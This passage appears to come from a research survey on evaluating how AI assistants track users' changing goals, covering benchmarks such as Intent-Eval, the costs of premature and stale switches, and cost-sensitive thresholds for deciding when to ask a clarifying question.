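| Revisions and switches | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| Reveals, revisions and switches | 82.0% | 80.5% |

Two revisions alone lower GPT 5.5's score by only 2 points, less than two reveals do. Switches and combinations of the types cause most of the overall drop.

With all six transitions, GPT 5.5 also fell from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on web research and from 86% to 80% on software repair. Three other models, including GPT 5.1, dropped to zero on software repair. Tack and colleagues report that several agents reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching through code. When they raised the limit to 200 for two models, one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer showed a drop, which suggests that the zeros reflect the limit more than a failure to follow the user's intent.

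A longer conversation might lower accuracy even if the user's goal stayed the same, so the researchers ran a control with GPT 5.1 on GSM8K. The model scored 87.0% on four-turn conversations with one transition of each type. It scored 87.5% when three turns repeating earlier content were added, and 82.0% when those turns were used for three more transitions instead. The two seven-turn versions differ by 11 problems out of 200. Repeating a request may also remind the model of it, so other kinds of extra turns could still lower accuracy.

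Two further tests help separate identifying the goal from acting on it. In the first, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 after each turn to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time in conversations with two revisions and 82% in those with two switches. In the second, they restated the correct goal to GPT 5.5 at every turn of the database conversations with switches. Its score rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached on single messages. Some final answers are therefore wrong even when the model has been given the right goal, and a final-answer score can't distinguish these from missed shifts.

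### Other tests without rejected proposals

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IACM-RL*, trained agents to handle interruptions and built a benchmark called DynamicIntent, with 2,550 human-checked test conversations about alarms, navigation, payments and similar tasks. In one training example, a user sets an alarm for 7:00 and then moves it to 6:30. Their measure of stale-goal persistence is

$$\text{stale rate} = \frac{100}{|\mathcal{T}_{\text{mod}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{mod}}} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{P}_t \cap S_t \neq \varnothing\bigr],$$

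where $\mathcal{T}_{\text{mod}}$ is the set of turns on which the user modifies something, $S_t$ contains the values the user has just replaced, and $\hat{P}_t$ contains the values the agent uses. Always adopting the latest change gives a stale rate of 0, the best possible. A separate score for switching tasks covers only turns where the user interrupts with a new one. The benchmark does include 378 simple conversations with no change, but there the user never suggests one, so an over-eager agent has nothing to adopt.

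Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing premature switching. They insert small talk and fake tasks into 500 conversations whose original task stays in effect. Three small-talk messages cut the accuracy of their trained agent's tool calls from 83.2% to 50.7%, and three fake tasks with five small-talk messages cut it to 36.8%. With the same fake tasks and small talk, an agent trained without their method for tracking the user's goal fell from 81.8% to 25.6%. But the benchmark's interruption scenarios require the agent to serve an unrelated new request, while similar requests count as interference in this test. The results also don't separate tool calls made for a fake task from other mistakes.

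*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents work with people who can answer questions, correct drafts and approve actions. Only 18 of its 397 tasks are in the category "Dynamic Goal Revision", so one task changes the category's success rate by 5.6 points. One of the benchmark's scores rewards an agent for incorporating human feedback, but none counts how often the agent adopts a change the user has turned down. The closest measure is a safety rate on 35 tasks, which checks that the agent takes no protected action without approval. Letting the agent and a simulated person work as partners raised this rate by an average of 26.9 points over full automation. That is useful evidence about permission to act, but an agent can have approval to make a booking and still book a month the user had rejected.

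InterruptBench and the adaptation measures in Drift-Bench++ have the same gap, since both cover only changes that alter the correct answer.

### What conversation costs without a change

A matched test also needs a version in which nothing interrupts the user, because models lose accuracy in conversation even when the goal stays fixed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compares complete instructions with the same instructions revealed in pieces over several turns. Aptitude, roughly how well a model does in its better runs, fell by 16% on average when the instructions were split. Unreliability was the larger problem. A model's best and worst runs on the same split instruction differed by an average of 50 percentage points.

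The paper identifies four causes. Models offer full answers too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on those answers. They also give too much weight to the first and last turns, and they write long replies whose assumptions distract from what the user said. Several of these could be mistaken for stale-goal persistence. A model that guessed a value at turn 2 and still uses it at turn 6 may be relying on its own guess rather than an earlier user request. A model that neglects middle turns could also miss a change that comes up there, whether the user accepts or rejects it.

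### Intent-Eval's four versions

Chen and colleagues adapted 414 of these split tasks for Intent-Eval, a benchmark they published in September 2026. It has 104 tool-calling tasks, 100 programming tasks, 107 database queries and 103 school mathematics problems. For each task, they chose one requirement to change: a tool setting, a function name, a query condition or output field, or a number. They kept a change only if it was unambiguous, affected nothing else and could be checked automatically. For the database tasks, they also ran the original and changed queries and discarded any change that left the result the same.

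Each task then becomes four conversations that differ in what happens after the user introduces the chosen requirement. In the uninterrupted version, the user goes on to the next detail. The neutral version adds two questions about the requirement, such as why the number of bags matters. In the other two, the user proposes a change and rejects or accepts it in the next message. The proposal is worded the same way in both, and the decision never repeats the proposed value, so a model can't succeed by looking for the last number mentioned. The user then supplies the remaining details, and the researchers score only the final reply.

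They also put whole tasks into single messages, including versions that end with a proposal and a decision. These are the averages over the eight models in the main results.

| Version | In one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, uninterrupted | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Neutral clarification | not tested | 51.0% |
| Change accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |
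| Revised task stated directly | 90.9% | not tested |

The revised tasks are barely harder than the originals when stated directly, so their difficulty doesn't explain the losses. Splitting the task over several turns lowers accuracy by 36.3 points, far more than any proposal does. Adding two neutral questions lowers it by another 4.4. Compared with the neutral version, an accepted change lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points and a rejected one by 3.6. Much of the apparent loss from a change may therefore come from discussing the requirement at all.

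A model can get a decision wrong without forgetting anything over several turns. In a single message, adding a proposal and an acceptance lowers the success rate by 5.7 points compared with stating the revised task directly, and adding a proposal and a rejection lowers it by 7.5 points compared with the original task. The corresponding losses in conversation are nearly the same, at 5.6 and 8.1 points, though they are proportionally larger because only 55.4% of conversations succeed without an interruption.

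Averaging the published results by type of task gives a less uniform picture.

| Type of task | Uninterrupted | Neutral | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.1% | 62.0% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
| Programming | 74.8% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| Database queries | 38.7% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 31.8% |
| Tool calls | 45.6% | 41.5% | 41.8% | 40.9% |

Programming accounts for about two thirds of the overall drop in scores after neutral questions. Claude Sonnet 5's programming score, for example, fell from 88% to 58% after two questions about the function's name, but was 88% when the user changed the name. This is hard to explain as confusion about the user's goal. In the mathematics and database tasks, neutral questions did little harm, and a rejected change clearly did more harm than an accepted one, so these tasks are better evidence that models act on proposals the user has rejected.

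### Models that lean in opposite directions

The average also hides differences between models. Combining the four types of task gives these results for four of the eight.

| Model | Uninterrupted | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 44.0% | 30.2% |
| The model listed as 3.7-Flash | 62.3% | 45.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 63.0% | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1% | 62.1% | 58.2% |

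A test with only accepted changes would rate the first two models as nearly equal. After a rejection, however, 3.7-Flash succeeds almost twice as often as Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B loses far more accuracy to rejected changes than to accepted ones, and 3.7-Flash does the reverse. Most of the latter's trouble is in programming, where it scored 94% when the user kept the function's name and 44% when the user changed it. (It also managed only 68% after neutral questions, so some of those failures had another cause.)

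Paired accuracy would measure how often each model handles both decisions correctly on the same task. The published percentages give only an upper limit on paired accuracy, which is 30.2% for Qwen3-8B.

### Rejected and superseded values in the errors

A wrong final answer doesn't show which goal the model was pursuing, so Chen and colleagues searched the failed replies for the value that should not have been in effect. They counted only new errors, meaning tasks that a model solved in the uninterrupted version but failed after a decision, and pooled ten models, the eight plus two smaller ones. The rejected value appeared in 446 of 748 new errors after a rejection (59.6%), and the superseded value appeared in 201 of 649 after an acceptance (31.0%).

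Two of their examples show such errors. One user considers raising a worker's pay per task from 80 to 90 cents and decides against it, but GPT-5.6-Luna calculates with 90 anyway. Another user raises a car payment from 20% to 21% of a paycheck, but Claude Sonnet 5 keeps deducting 20%.

The search covers explanations and comments as well as the answer, so it would also count a reply that mentions a rejected value only to dismiss it. The researchers don't give a baseline for how often correct replies contain such values. The percentages are therefore not rates of premature switching and stale-goal persistence, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that these models adopt rejected changes more readily than they keep following outdated requirements.

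Many of the new errors may also have little to do with the change. After an acceptance, 649 tasks went from right to wrong, but judging by the accuracy figures, about 442 went from wrong to right. After a rejection, 748 went from right to wrong and about 345 from wrong to right. One would expect changes in both directions from models whose results vary as much from run to run as those in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*.

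The net losses are 403 tasks after a rejection and 207 after an acceptance, close to the 446 and 201 errors that contain the wrong value. Confusion about the decision might account for most of the net loss, but similar totals don't prove that these are the same errors. Repeating the uninterrupted conversations would show how many new errors appear when nothing changes.

### Repeated rejections

Some users consider several alternatives before staying with their first choice. To test such cases, Chen and colleagues had the user propose and reject up to four changes to the same requirement, using the 372 tasks for which they had four different proposals. A parallel series added the same number of messages, but these were neutral questions. The averages for four open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-4-26B) were as follows.

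| Interruptions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | 47.6% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| Rejected changes | 47.6% | 32.2% | 27.1% | 25.9% | 26.8% |

Four rejected changes lowered the score by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 for neutral questions. The first rejection alone lowered it by 15.4, and the last two made almost no difference. An assistant that always adopted the latest proposal would lose all its points at the first rejection and none afterwards, an extreme version of this pattern. These models are among the weaker ones in the study, so the others may not show a drop of the same size, although Chen and colleagues report the same general trend in six more.

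A separate series added neutral questions after a single decision to test whether the confusion wore off. It didn't. With four pairs of questions, accuracy was another 2.7 points lower after a rejection and another 3.5 points lower after an acceptance.

### Training can exchange one error for the other

Chen and colleagues then trained the same four models on conversations of all four kinds. Ordinary fine-tuning taught each model to reproduce correct final answers. Their method, Intent-OPSD, lets the model answer from the full conversation and adjusts the model towards the predictions of an unchanged copy that sees only the task in effect. The two methods had these effects on Qwen3-8B.

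| Qwen3-8B | Tool calls, accepted | Tool calls, rejected | Mathematics, accepted | Mathematics, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2% | 39.4% | 54.4% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.7% | 57.7% | 59.2% | 28.2% |
| Intent-OPSD | 66.3% | 55.8% | 64.1% | 23.3% |

On tool calls, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 18 points after a rejection and lowered it by 14 points after an acceptance. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same trade-off. The training mix could be part of the reason, because the original requirement stays in effect in three of the four versions of each task, which favours a model that sticks to it. But the mix can't be the whole explanation, since it had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B in mathematics.

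The fine-tuned model's average over all four versions of the tool-calling tasks rose from 46.9% to 57.2%, so anyone reading only the average would miss that it had become worse at accepting changes. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how often users accept what they propose. Let $q$ be the share of proposals that users accept. Counting only conversations with a proposal, the two versions of the model are equally accurate when

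$$46.2q + 39.4(1-q) = 31.7q + 57.7(1-q),$$

which gives $q \approx 0.56$. If users accept more than 56% of their proposals, the untrained model makes fewer errors.

Training can reduce one error without increasing the other. Intent-OPSD improved results after both accepted and rejected changes on tool calls, and ordinary fine-tuning improved both for Gemma. In mathematics, however, Intent-OPSD made Qwen3-8B worse at handling rejected changes. Across all four models and types of task, Intent-OPSD scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning after accepted changes (50.9% to 43.0%) but slightly lower after rejected ones (38.6% to 39.1%).

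These results also cast doubt on a small experiment in which Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on conversations with changing goals. Training raised its accuracy on such conversations from 64% to 76%, with no loss on single messages. Since every change in their conversations takes effect, the model may have learned to follow the user's goal better or simply to adopt whatever comes last. Testing it on conversations with rejected changes would show which it learned.

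### What the final reply leaves out

Intent-Eval scores only one reply per conversation, so it can't measure how long an assistant takes to detect a change. In the example with the bags, one assistant could keep the original number throughout. Another could switch to 2 as soon as the user mentions it, keep that number for two replies after the user rejects it, and return to 4 at the end. Both would get full marks. The benchmark also can't detect that an assistant switched before the user decided, unless the mistake is still present in the last reply. Tack and colleagues' main results have the same limitation, which they call a deliberate trade-off.

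Their experiment with GPT 5.1 suggests a remedy. After every user message, a tester could copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy which value is in effect. The answers would show when the model adopts a change and whether it does so before the user decides, without disturbing the original conversation. A model might still state the right value and then act on the wrong one, as GPT 5.5 did when the researchers restated the goal, so the tester would also need to score the final reply.

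The conversations are also simpler than many real ones. They involve one requirement at a time, and the user announces each decision in the message after the proposal. The design doesn't include silent shifts or proposals the user never returns to.

Finally, these Intent-Eval percentages count every error equally, regardless of its consequences. A program with the wrong function name will probably fail the first time someone runs it, while a wrong total on an invoice can look plausible.

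## What each error costs, and when to switch, stay or ask

The harm a wrong reply does depends on how easily the action can be undone, how many replies the error lasts, how soon the user notices it, if ever, and how much work it takes to repair. A list of restaurants in the wrong city irritates the user briefly. If the assistant buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month, the user loses the full fare, even if the assistant corrects itself in its next reply.

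### Two cases with opposite costs

Stale-goal persistence can be a much worse error than a premature switch. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a roofer 3,000 euros on Friday, then writes on Thursday that the roofer never came and the payment is off. If the agent misses this message, it sends the money. The bank may be unable to recall it, the user may not check the account for a week, and getting the money back could take a lawyer. If the user had only been grumbling about the roofer and the agent stopped the payment by mistake, the roofer would be paid a day or two late.

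In another conversation, switching too early is the worse error. A user who has a hotel room booked for a festival weekend writes, "Honestly, I sometimes wonder why we're going at all." If the agent treats this as a decision and cancels the booking, the user may lose the room for good and find out only on arrival. If the user did want to cancel and the agent kept the room, the user would probably send a clearer message, perhaps while cancellation was still free.

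In both cases the more harmful error is the one that ends in an irreversible action. The agent sends the money if it wrongly stays with the old goal, and it deletes the booking if it wrongly switches to a new one. The ratio of harm from a late switch to harm from a premature one therefore depends on the action, and it can vary widely within one conversation.

Whether the user is likely to notice an error can also be a reason to switch or to stay, depending on the task. Someone who has just asked about Porto will see at once that the assistant has switched late if the reply is still about Lisbon, but may overlook a premature switch that moves a long list of flights from May to June. With scheduled payments and other background tasks, a late switch is easy to overlook because the user has stopped thinking about the old goal.

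### The threshold for switching

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains how to choose between actions when some errors are worse than others. The method starts from a cost matrix, which lists the cost of each action in each possible situation. The matrix below is for an assistant that must either adopt a new goal or keep the old one.

| | The goal has changed | The goal has not changed |
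|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 | $C_P$ |
| Stay | $C_S$ | 0 |

$C_P$ is the cost of a premature switch and $C_S$ the cost of staying with a stale goal. If $p$ is the probability that the goal has changed, given everything in the conversation so far, the expected costs are

$$\text{switch: } (1-p)\,C_P, \qquad \text{stay: } p\,C_S.$$

Switching is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_P < p\,C_S$, which rearranges to

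$$p > \frac{C_P}{C_P + C_S}.$$

With $C_P = 4$ and $C_S = 1$, the threshold is 0.8. At $p = 0.7$ the goal has probably changed, but the assistant should stay, because switching has an expected cost of 1.2 and staying has an expected cost of 0.7. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In the roofer example the costs are reversed, with $C_P = 1$ and $C_S = 4$, so the threshold is 0.2. If $p$ is above 0.2, the agent should stop the payment, even if it thinks the user is probably only complaining.

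Multiplying both costs by the same number does not change the threshold. Elkan concludes that a two-by-two cost matrix has only one degree of freedom for making decisions. For the choice between switching and staying, that is the cost ratio, $C_P/C_S$, so we don't need to price either error in euros.

The zeros in the matrix are a simplification, since even a correct switch to Porto means redoing the itinerary. Each error's cost should be the cost of the wrong action minus the cost of the right one in the same situation. If a stale reply has a cost of 1 and a correct switch has a rework cost of 0.2, then $C_S$ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.83.

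Elkan warns against measuring the entries of one cost matrix from different starting points. The cost matrix published with a dataset on German loan applicants has a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two outcomes. The 1 is profit the bank missed, since a refusal leaves its accounts unchanged. Elkan compares a bank that has one applicant for each of these four outcomes with a bank that lends to four people who all repay. Their accounts differ by 8, but their costs in the matrix differ by only 6.

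This mistake can distort a comparison between assistants that served different users, since one of them may have faced more genuine changes of goal. It doesn't affect the decision about any single applicant, because the differences within each column are correct. It also wouldn't affect a comparison of two assistants, like A and B, on identical conversations.

$C_S$ also depends on how many stale replies the assistant would give before noticing the change. If the user's next message will make the goal clear, the assistant would give only one, so $C_S$ is 1. If it would give four, $C_S$ is 4, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

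### When a question is worth its price

An assistant can also ask. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read each email opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Horvitz derived the two thresholds that separate these responses.

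The same can be done for changes of goal. Suppose a question costs $C_Q$, including the user's effort and any delay, and the answer settles the matter. Asking is cheaper than staying when $C_Q < p\,C_S$ and cheaper than switching when $C_Q < (1-p)\,C_P$. It is therefore the best choice when

$$\frac{C_Q}{C_S} < p < 1 - \frac{C_Q}{C_P}.$$

With $C_P = 4$, $C_S = 1$ and $C_Q = 0.5$, the assistant should ask when $p$ lies between 0.5 and 0.875.

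| Probability that the goal changed | Cost of staying | Cost of switching | Cost of asking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.50 | stay |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | stay or ask |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 | ask |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | ask |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.50 | ask or switch |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | switch |

A question is most valuable at the old threshold of 0.8, where switching and staying are equally bad. Asking is never worthwhile if its cost exceeds 0.8 or, in general, $C_P C_S/(C_P + C_S)$.

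Many systems instead ask when they are most uncertain. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) presents a memory for assistants that track a user's preferences over weeks. When a new statement contradicts the record, the system can keep the old preference, revise it, limit it to one context, hold the new statement until something confirms it, or ask. It asks when the entropy of its probabilities over the possible actions, a standard measure of uncertainty, exceeds a fixed level.

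With two possibilities, entropy is highest at $p = 0.5$, where a question in the example is barely worth asking. Entropy is also the same at 0.15 and 0.85, although asking is worthwhile at 0.85 and wastes the user's time at 0.15.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that estimates how much the user's answer to a clarifying question would improve the result and asks only if the improvement outweighs the penalty for asking. In an experiment on ambiguous factual questions, when REVOIR ran on GPT-5.4-mini and the assistant's answer was final, two methods that ask in order to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

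When the assistant can ask, the size of the costs matters as well as their ratio. If $C_P$ and $C_S$ both rise tenfold and a question still costs 0.5, the threshold for switching without asking stays at 0.8, but the range of probabilities in which asking is best widens to between 0.05 and about 0.99. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes this into account by weighing the ambiguity of a request, the seriousness of a mistake and the user's effort. In one test, the agent earns 1 point for guessing an animal correctly and 10 for diagnosing a disease. If each question costs 0.1 points, it must raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points to be worth asking in the animal game, but by only 1 percentage point in the diagnosis. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost.

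Horvitz points out that the harm each error does depends on the user's circumstances. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because inaction then does more harm.

An assistant can sometimes reduce the harm of being wrong by doing less. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. An agent that is unsure about the roofer could put the transfer on hold and ask. Even if the user doesn't answer until Monday, the worst result is a late payment.

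The user's ability to correct a mistake has a similar effect. If the user can fix a wrong switch with one short correction, its penalty might be 0.6. The threshold for switching then falls to 0.375, and a question with a penalty of 0.5 is never worth asking. REVOIR takes the possibility of correction into account. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, comparing assistants whose first answer was final with assistants whose users could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, including corrections, while the other methods needed more of both. But the researchers assume that a correction takes the same effort as answering a question. This is reasonable if the user only has to correct a sentence on a screen, but it greatly understates the effort if the assistant has deleted a booking.

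### If the probabilities, answers or costs are wrong

The thresholds work only if the assistant's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when it gives a change an 80% probability, the change is real about 80% of the time. If it reports 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, it will switch at an expected cost of 1.2, although asking would have cost 0.5.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-8B, could weigh a smaller reward against its uncertainty. The model could answer a factual question immediately or look something up first, which reduced the reward for a correct answer by a stated factor. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correction fitted on separate questions cut this gap to 0.029.

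With the corrected figures in its prompt, the model adjusted its lookups much more closely to the penalty for making them, although its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. The effect was larger in an abstract guessing game. The model followed the best policy in 23% of games without the relevant probabilities and in 94% with them, so it could evidently do the reasoning once it had good numbers.

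Training on rewards did not fix the problem by itself. In a programming task, the trained model always tested a file's format before running any code, even when tests carried the larger penalty. Ding and colleagues set penalties for lookups and tests, not for questions to a user. A model's calibration on facts may also be a poor guide to its calibration on changes of goal. Hossain and colleagues' system judges such changes, but they publish no calibration figure because its probabilities are not comparable with those of the other methods they tested.

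Probabilities that are accurate on a benchmark can also be wrong for real users. Elkan derives a correction for when only the base rate differs. Suppose half the possible changes in a benchmark are genuine, but only a fifth are among real users. A reported probability of 0.9 should then drop to 0.69, which changes the best action in the example from switching to asking. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 500 emails that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. Its estimates would have been too high for a user who rarely received invitations, until it learned from that user's own email.

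Answers can be wrong too. A user may say yes without reading the question, or may not have decided yet. If an answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and the assistant follows it, the expected cost of asking becomes

$$C_Q + \varepsilon\,\bigl[p\,C_S + (1-p)\,C_P\bigr].$$

When 10% of answers are wrong ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), the range in which asking is best shrinks from 0.5–0.875 to about 0.69–0.84, and it disappears once almost 19% are wrong. Hossain and colleagues prove a version of this for two errors of equal cost, where asking is better if the cost of the question plus the rate of wrong answers is below the error rate without a question. They did not test this with fallible answers when they replayed 40 people's conversation histories; the system took each answer from stored labels the participants had provided.

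The formulas also treat costs as fixed amounts that add up. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) drops this assumption for questions. In its model, several agents share one person who is only sometimes available and can answer one question per period. The model assigns separate costs to notifying the person, to each answer and to every period in which a task remains unfinished. While an agent waits, it can search for the answer itself or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it.

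In their model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can do that work while it waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on everything else in the queue, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. The model assumes that all answers are correct and that the missing requirement never changes. If the goal changes, work that an agent does while it waits may serve the old goal and have to be thrown away.

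The harm from repeated errors may not simply add up either. Four stale replies in a row could make a user give up, while the same four spread over a long conversation might only be annoying. If a user sees at once that the assistant has moved to June, a second reply about June may do almost no further harm.

### Ranking assistants without knowing the costs

An evaluator can often compare two assistants without settling on a cost ratio. If an assistant gives $P$ premature and $S$ stale replies, and each reply of a kind costs the same, its total cost is $C_P P + C_S S$. In this formula $C_P$ is the cost of one premature reply. Suppose assistant X gives more premature replies than assistant Y but fewer stale ones. Then X is better if

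$$\frac{C_P}{C_S} < \frac{S_Y - S_X}{P_X - P_Y}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even cost ratio, the value at which the ranking reverses. In the trip conversation, A gave two premature replies and B gave four stale ones, so the break-even ratio is $4/2 = 2$, and A is better only if a premature reply costs less than twice as much as a stale one. G made both switches two turns early, so it gave four premature replies.

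| Comparison | Premature replies | Stale replies | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 and 0 | 0 and 4 | A if the ratio is below 2, otherwise B |
| G and B | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | G if the ratio is below 1, otherwise B |
| A and G | 2 and 4 | 0 and 0 | A at any ratio |

Anyone who publishes a ranking should include the break-even ratio. A reader who books travel for clients may think a premature reply is ten times as bad as a stale one and choose B, while someone who brainstorms with the assistant may choose A.

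The evaluator also has to state whether errors are counted per reply or per switch. A's two premature replies belong to a single switch to June. If the evaluator counts that switch as one error but still counts B's errors per reply, the break-even ratio is 4. The result is equivalent because the switch lasted two replies, but a reader who mixed up the two figures could pick the wrong assistant. The ratio is also unstable when there are few errors. One more premature reply from A would lower the per-reply ratio from 2 to 1.33, so a real test needs many conversations and a margin of error.

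Results from Hossain and colleagues show how informative the ratio can be. Their 480 test conversations include real changes of preference, and also sarcasm, typos and weak hints that should change nothing. The rates below are for three memory systems.

| System | Genuine changes followed | False changes adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Recency RAG, which favours recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| StateMem, which replaces whatever a new statement contradicts | 81.5% | 24.1% |
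| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE beats StateMem however the two errors are weighted, because it misses fewer genuine changes and adopts fewer false ones. Recency RAG follows slightly more genuine changes than CAPTURE but adopts far more false ones. With equal numbers of genuine and false changes, it would be the better choice only if adopting a false change did less than about 7% as much harm as missing a genuine one. This figure is approximate because the researchers judge genuine changes by the assistant's responses and false ones by what enters its memory. Few users would consider false changes so minor, so the ranking is fairly safe. If genuine changes were ten times as common as false ones, however, the threshold would rise to about 70%, and the choice would be much closer.

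Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat clarifications similarly. They subtract $\alpha$ points from an answer's score, which runs from 0 to 1, for each question or correction, and compare the methods over a range of $\alpha$. REVOIR scores highest when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.008 if the first answer is final, and when it exceeds 0.002 if the user can correct it. At 0.008, it would take 125 clarifications to cancel out a perfect answer, so REVOIR does best even if users mind questions only slightly. The comparison uses each method's best settings at every value of $\alpha$, which assumes that whoever deploys the assistant knows how much its users dislike questions.

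### Where the weights could come from

User studies would be the most direct way to estimate how much harm each error does. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which deals with the timing of questions during long tasks, cites two older studies of interruptions. In 2004 Adamczyk and Bailey showed that the outcome of a task depends on when an interruption comes, and in 2008 Mark and colleagues measured the burden of recovering from a badly timed one. These findings help estimate the burden of asking a question, but not the harm from a stale reply or a premature switch.

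Hossain and colleagues had participants rate pairs of outputs without knowing which system produced each one. CAPTURE averaged 4.1 and StateMem 3.8. The ratings cover whole outputs, so they don't measure how much a missed change annoyed people compared with a falsely detected one.

No study seems to have measured both errors with the same users yet. One could give people matched conversations in which the assistant either misses an accepted change or adopts a rejected one, then record how long they take to notice, how much work they do to fix the error and whether they would use the assistant again.

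Repair effort is easier to measure. An evaluator can count the messages, edits or minutes between an error and its full repair. This works well for documents and plans, but it fails for errors the user never notices, which are counted as needing no repair, and for errors that can't be repaired.

A company that runs an assistant can search its records for real losses, often of money, such as refunds, reversed payments, cancelled bookings and abandoned conversations. But the records don't show when users quietly put up with a wrong result, and a cancelled booking doesn't show whether the assistant made a mistake or the user changed plans again. Users' behaviour can also reveal harms that they would find hard to state. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent reading a message before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, so he made LookOut wait longer before offering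 help with those.

In most recent experiments, the evaluators choose the weights. Dong and colleagues decided that a diagnosis was worth ten animals, and in Drift-Bench++ a rejected proposal uses up twice as much patience as a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't penalize messages up to a word limit, then raise the penalty steadily until it reaches 1 at twice the limit. These weights are good enough for testing whether an agent responds to penalties at all, but they aren't evidence of what users lose.

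Error counts can't replace weights. Intent-Eval found rejected values more often than superseded ones in failed replies, which suggests how often each error occurs but not how much harm it does.

Users could also set the weights themselves. LookOut let its users enter either the values of the different outcomes or the two thresholds. Rearranging the formula above shows that a threshold $t$ implies a ratio of weights $C_P/C_S = t/(1-t)$. Someone who wants the assistant to switch only when it is 90% sure therefore treats a premature switch as 9 times as bad as a stale reply. At 95% the ratio is 19. Few people have a firm view on whether they mean 90% or 95%, so asking about concrete cases is probably better, such as how many replies about the wrong city they would accept to avoid one wrongly deleted booking.

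### Whether one weight can fit all users and tasks

A single cost ratio for every user and task is hard to defend. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the full amount. In the example, refusing a payment gains the bank 20 dollars if it is fraudulent and loses 20 dollars if it is legitimate, while approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount. On those figures, the bank should refuse a 10-dollar payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, and a 1,000-dollar payment if it is above about 4%. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) summarises a paper Elkan wrote with Zadrozny on cases where both the costs and the probabilities vary and are unknown in advance, so a system has to learn to estimate both.

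Averaging the ratios doesn't help. Suppose 90% of an assistant's decisions concern drafts, with a cost ratio of 1, and 10% concern bookings, with a ratio of 31. The average ratio is 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8, but the right threshold is 0.5 for drafts and about 0.97 for bookings. At $p = 0.7$, the assistant would keep an outdated draft it should have changed. At $p = 0.9$, it would change a booking at an expected cost of 3.1 stale replies, compared with 0.9 for leaving the booking alone.

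An evaluator who reports only the share of correct replies is still giving premature and stale replies equal weight, a ratio of 1. For most evaluations, it would be better to group tasks by whether the assistant is writing something, taking a reversible action or taking an irreversible one, and to report the number of premature and stale replies and the break-even ratio for each group. Users within a group will still have different ratios, but if these all fall on the same side of the break-even ratio, the ranking holds for all of them. Otherwise, the evaluator should say which users each assistant suits.

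## The trade-off between fast detection and false alarms

How many premature and stale replies an assistant gives depends on how cautious it is and how well it understands the user, so a latency measured at one level of caution means little by itself. An assistant that treated every message as a change of goal, and guessed the new goal correctly whenever there was one, would have a latency of 0 on every shift, but it would also raise 17 false alarms in the trip conversation.

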